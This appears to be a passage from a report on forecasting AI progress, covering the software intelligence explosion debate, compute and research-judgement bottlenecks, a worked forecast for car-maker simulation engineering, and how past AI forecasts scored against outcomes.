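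The last of these is the weakest. Suppose a company's research chips can run three experiments a year at the scale of its best model. If software becomes twice as efficient, they can run six experiments at that scale. But the company will use the same improvement to train a better model, and an experiment at the new model's scale would take twice as much computing on the old software. The company can therefore still run only three a year at the scale of its best model. Whitfill and Wu make this point, and add that learning from small experiments changes their conditions only if AI keeps getting better at it, because a fixed advantage gives a single jump in speed.

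In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing used for one kind of Astra training and experiments fell by 59%. Researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. So they had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if computing was scarce. The episode doesn't show how much less they learned from those experiments than they would have from the Astra work.

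Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. An AI company could get much better evidence by randomly giving some research teams half their usual computing for three months, then having people who don't know which teams those were rate every team's results. If the teams with less computing produced 90% as much as the others, computing would limit research much less than if they produced half as much.

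In practice, the number of chips is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. More chips can speed up progress whether or not a software explosion is possible. They also make the companies' evidence harder to interpret, because a research group with far more computing would work faster even if its AI help did nothing.

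The largest models take months to train, and a better training method can't help with research until somebody has used it to train a model. Eth and Davidson calculate that training time may only delay an intelligence explosion, not prevent it. If the first training run takes two months and each run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each run takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months.

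But shorter runs use up some of the gains. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could make its runs 3 times shorter and use the remaining factor of 10 for a better model. It could do this each time if returns were far above 1, but with returns of 1.07 it would have almost no gains to spare for shorter runs. It could also improve models without retraining them from scratch, for example by giving them better tools, though nobody knows how much that would help.

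### Judgement about what to try

Better research judgement could ease the shortage of computing. If one experiment in ten normally leads to a useful improvement, an AI that chose experiments well enough to raise that to one in five would get twice as many improvements from the same chips. Tadepalli's model counts better-than-human judgement only as higher efficiency at choosing experiments, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which some other forecasts rely on. This omission makes an explosion look less likely than it may be, though the model also leaves out experiments, which has the opposite effect.

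Anthropic has run a limited test of models' judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

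Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that the model had better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model faced the same moments. Even so, a choice within one session is much smaller than deciding what a team should work on for the next year.

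Anthropic argues that AI research can speed up a great deal without such judgement, because most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, which Claude is very good at. People could then spend nearly all their time choosing directions, and each could oversee far more work. This is plausible for a while, but the share of the work left to people would have to keep shrinking, which is the capability condition again.

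### Would the weak areas catch up?

Even an explosion in AI research wouldn't automatically produce general AI. Tadepalli's capability measure covers only AI research tasks, so AI could in principle take over all of them and still be unable to run a wind tunnel. The objection to premise 4 therefore works only if better AI research also leads to AI that is better at everything else.

For computer-based work, the step from faster AI research to general AI is fairly easy. AI research agents are weakest at noticing their own mistakes, choosing good questions and knowing which results to trust. These weaknesses are also the main difference between an agent that can write a solver file and one that can do an engineer's job. A company that fixed them to speed up its own research would probably also close much of the gap in simulation engineering. Once research was cheap, the company could also afford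 to work on weaknesses that had been too unprofitable to fix.

Unlike AI research, physical work can't be done entirely on computers. AI researchers might quickly build a system to predict the drag of a completely new type of vehicle, but they would still have to wait for wind tunnel measurements to train it on. Finding a way to learn from fewer measurements would help much more than building the system faster. Anthropic expects robotics to advance soon after AI can improve itself, but accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

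Some sceptics doubt that AI progress will accelerate sharply. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI is getting better at many tasks instead of becoming superhuman at a few, and that it will not be intelligent enough to transform particular fields. The second claim looks weaker after what AI has since done in mathematics. The first still matters, because if AI improves at many tasks at once, the gaps in its abilities could close gradually without a sharp acceleration, and the uneven period would still end, but later.

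The broad measures show at most a mild acceleration so far. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose in a straight line from September 2024, at 14 points a year. During much of that time, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from almost nothing to more than 80%. Epoch reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the trend, and METR's doubling time has shortened from 131 days to about 110. A research loop could explain these changes, but so could the growth in computing. The straight line also doesn't rule out acceleration, because a one-point gain may represent more progress at the top of the index than at the bottom.

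On this evidence, an explosion within the next year or two is possible but far from certain, and a two- or threefold speed-up in software progress seems easier to defend. Even that would be a serious problem for premise 4 in fields where nearly all the work happens on a computer. Agents might learn to judge a simulation soon after learning to set one up, before a car maker had reorganised its engineering office around the first ability. Testing each car in the wind tunnel would still take as long as before.

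## What the argument changes in forecasts of AI progress

The year when general AI arrives, which forecasters usually use to sum up AI progress, is a poor guide to when a given field will speed up. AI can speed up a field once it can do that field's tasks, even if it still can't do the work it finds hardest.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

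An AI that had transformed simulation engineering but was mediocre at counselling would not count as AGI under this definition, so engineers' work could speed up decades before 2050. The definition also excludes physical occupations, so wind tunnel tests could still be slow after 2050 even if AGI arrived as forecast.

The experts' middle date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

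The wording of the question can matter even more. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same: AI doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and it being possible to build machines that do the same in every occupation. In its 2023 survey, Sarma and colleagues report, the median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see what could take the extra 69 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead, such as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This presents the uncertainty more honestly, but a 55-year range doesn't help an engineering office plan.

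### A forecast for simulation engineering

A forecast for one field starts with a list of its tasks. The forecaster estimates when AI will do each task well enough to take it over, finds the step that will then take longest, and states the result as a quantity people can count. The table does this for the car maker, counting working days from a request for a new rear window to the design decision. The numbers of days are invented, and the dates are rough guesses based on results such as agents' 96% success on adapted OpenFOAM cases and their 6 successes in 168 attempts at tasks that required several programs.

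| Step | Days today | When AI might do it reliably | Days after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what to simulate | 1 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| Geometry, mesh and settings | 6 | Now for cases like earlier ones, 2027–2028 for others | 1 |
| Solver run | 2 | Already automatic | 2 |
| Checking the result | 3 | 2027–2030 | 1 |
| Wind tunnel test, including the wait | 13 | No date | 13 |
| Design decision | 5 | Depends on the company | 5 |
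| Total | 30 | | 22.5 |

If AI takes over everything it can in the table, the company decides 1.3 times as fast as today. If AI never learns to check results, a decision takes 24.5 days, which is 1.2 times as fast. The company's testing policy matters much more. If earlier measurements showed that only one design in three needed the tunnel, the average would fall to about 14 days, more than twice as fast as today. Better checking might help the company get there, since it would want to trust its simulations before skipping tests.

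A forecaster could then predict that by the end of 2028, a company's median time from request to design decision will be at least a quarter shorter than in 2026. The company could meet that target by studying only easy changes, so it should also count validated studies per engineer. But that ratio can rise without any increase in output. If 20 engineers complete 100 validated studies a year and the company replaces 10 of the engineers with AI, the ratio doubles from 5 to 10 even if the total stays at 100. The total number of validated studies also has to rise before anyone can say that the field has accelerated.

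To forecast dates, Erdil recommends extrapolating trends only for tasks that AI already does passably. For other tasks, he would consider how difficult they are, including how much training data exists and how hard it is to get feedback. He also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast, which started from the tasks that language models could already help with. Acemoglu estimated that these made up about 20% of American work and that automating them was worthwhile in about 23% of cases, so AI would affect less than 5% of work and raise output by about 0.7% in ten years. Erdil thinks most of the gains will come from tasks that AI can't do yet. A task list for simulation engineering should therefore include such tasks, and the forecaster should revise it often.

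It is also unclear how good AI has to be before a company hands over a task. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but in April he cut the requirement to one year. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this moves the date only about six months earlier.

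A harder problem is that perhaps no finite time horizon is enough, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. An agent might work on a simulation for a month and still not know which result to doubt. For their forecasts, the three now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and a car maker could do the same using the speedup it measures among its engineers.

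Forecasts for single fields used to be too expensive for most companies. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. With AI forecasters, a car maker could update every row of the table each month. But Alexander lists conditional questions as an unsolved challenge, and "how much sooner would we decide if AI could check results?" is a conditional question.

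The steps in the last two rows also depend more on people and organisations than on AI. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters have predicted AI's capabilities much better than politics, economics and culture. If so, the forecast is weakest for the tunnel and the design decision, which take 18 of the 30 days.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

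| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
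| AI researchers in December 2024, AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI's abilities than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

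Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On the kind of curve AI was following, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

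Some people foresaw the progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 88% on a software test, where the result was 81%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the result was 82%. They also expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

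People who expected general AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as well as people who expected it sooner. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect general AI to come late, if they think benchmarks measure little of what general AI requires. So a person's predicted date for general AI is weak evidence of how well they can forecast progress in a particular field.

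The most famous predictions did worse. Of the five that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for being famous are a poor sample, but the successful one was about a narrow skill with clear answers. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Overall, forecasters underestimated what AI could do in mathematics and programming much more than they underestimated its effect on the economy.

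### Real unevenness or slow updating

The gap between 94% on FrontierMath in 2026 and AGI in 2050 could reflect real unevenness, since the institute's definition requires AI to excel in every non-physical occupation. But if that were the whole explanation, its panel should have forecast mathematics and programming well, and its forecasts for both were much too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but AI did so within a year.

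In the spring poll, the median expert expected the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the poll closed, METR published a figure for Claude Mythos Preview that was already 3.1 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares its panel's ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 with earlier ratings, but doesn't do the same for its AGI dates. On its scale, electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for AI that beats people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same year, so neither of the 2022 dates can have been very firm.

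In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% in about a fifth of that time. Dividing the 24 years to the experts' date of 2050 by the same factor of five gives a rough estimate of 2031. That is probably too early, because answers in mathematics are easy to check and AI companies worked hard on it. Dividing by 2.5 instead would give about 2036. The experts' date is probably too late, but we can't tell by how much from the record in mathematics.

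Other forecasters have revised their forecasts quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even their model with the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

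METR's estimate is important evidence if it is right, but it is a single, uncertain estimate for one company. It measures the speed of AI research, so the forecast for all white-collar work still depends on how quickly the gains spread to other fields.

The choice between 2028 and 2050 matters less to the car maker than it may seem, because among the steps in the table it mainly affects when AI can check results. Having AI do that would directly save two days out of 30.

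### Measuring whether the gains spread

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025) compares a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, AI keeps improving on well-defined tasks with clear answers, and Amdahl's law limits its effect on everything else. In the fast one, the training that worked for mathematics and programming extends to tasks without clear answers, agents learn to handle messy settings, and people beyond the early adopters start using AI for long tasks.

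The best evidence for rapid spread comes from ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 tasks. They mostly found steady improvement on many tasks at once, which they call a rising tide, rather than abrupt jumps on a few kinds of task at a time, which they call a crashing wave. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will have success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

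The study covered only text-based tasks that language models could attempt, so it provides little evidence about wind tunnels or engineering programs with menus. It also counted work that was just good enough as a success. Epoch AI's employee standard is much stricter, which helps explain why the two rows about office and research work in the table below differ so much.

| Indicator | Latest value | What would suggest rapid spread |
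|---|---|---|
| Text-based job tasks, barely sufficient quality (Mertens and colleagues) | Above 70%, third quarter of 2025 | Above 90% well before 2030 |
| Epoch AI's own work, employee standard | No model met it on any task, November 2026 | Models meet it on most tasks |
| Engineering work across several programs in a fixed order | 6 of 168 attempts, 2026 | Most attempts succeed |
| Code and finished work in firms using agents | 30% more code, no clear rise in finished work, March 2026 | Finished work rises almost as much as code |
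| Speed-up of Anthropic's AI progress due to AI (Lifland and colleagues) | About 1.7 times, November 2026 | A continued rise, along with gains outside AI research |

The number of people using AI is a weaker indicator. Stewart reported in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use had more than doubled, but people can use a chatbot for emails every day without doing their main work any faster.

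Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if certain events occur, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help or automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. METR's November update put the 50% time horizon at about a working week, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months it would reach two weeks around March 2027 and four weeks by that summer. But that milestone would show only that software agents had kept improving.

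For simulation engineering, the row on work across several programs is more informative. If agents succeeded in most attempts at this work by the end of 2027, engineering would be following software with a short delay. If they still failed nearly all of them while software agents handled month-long projects, the unevenness would seem much more likely to last.
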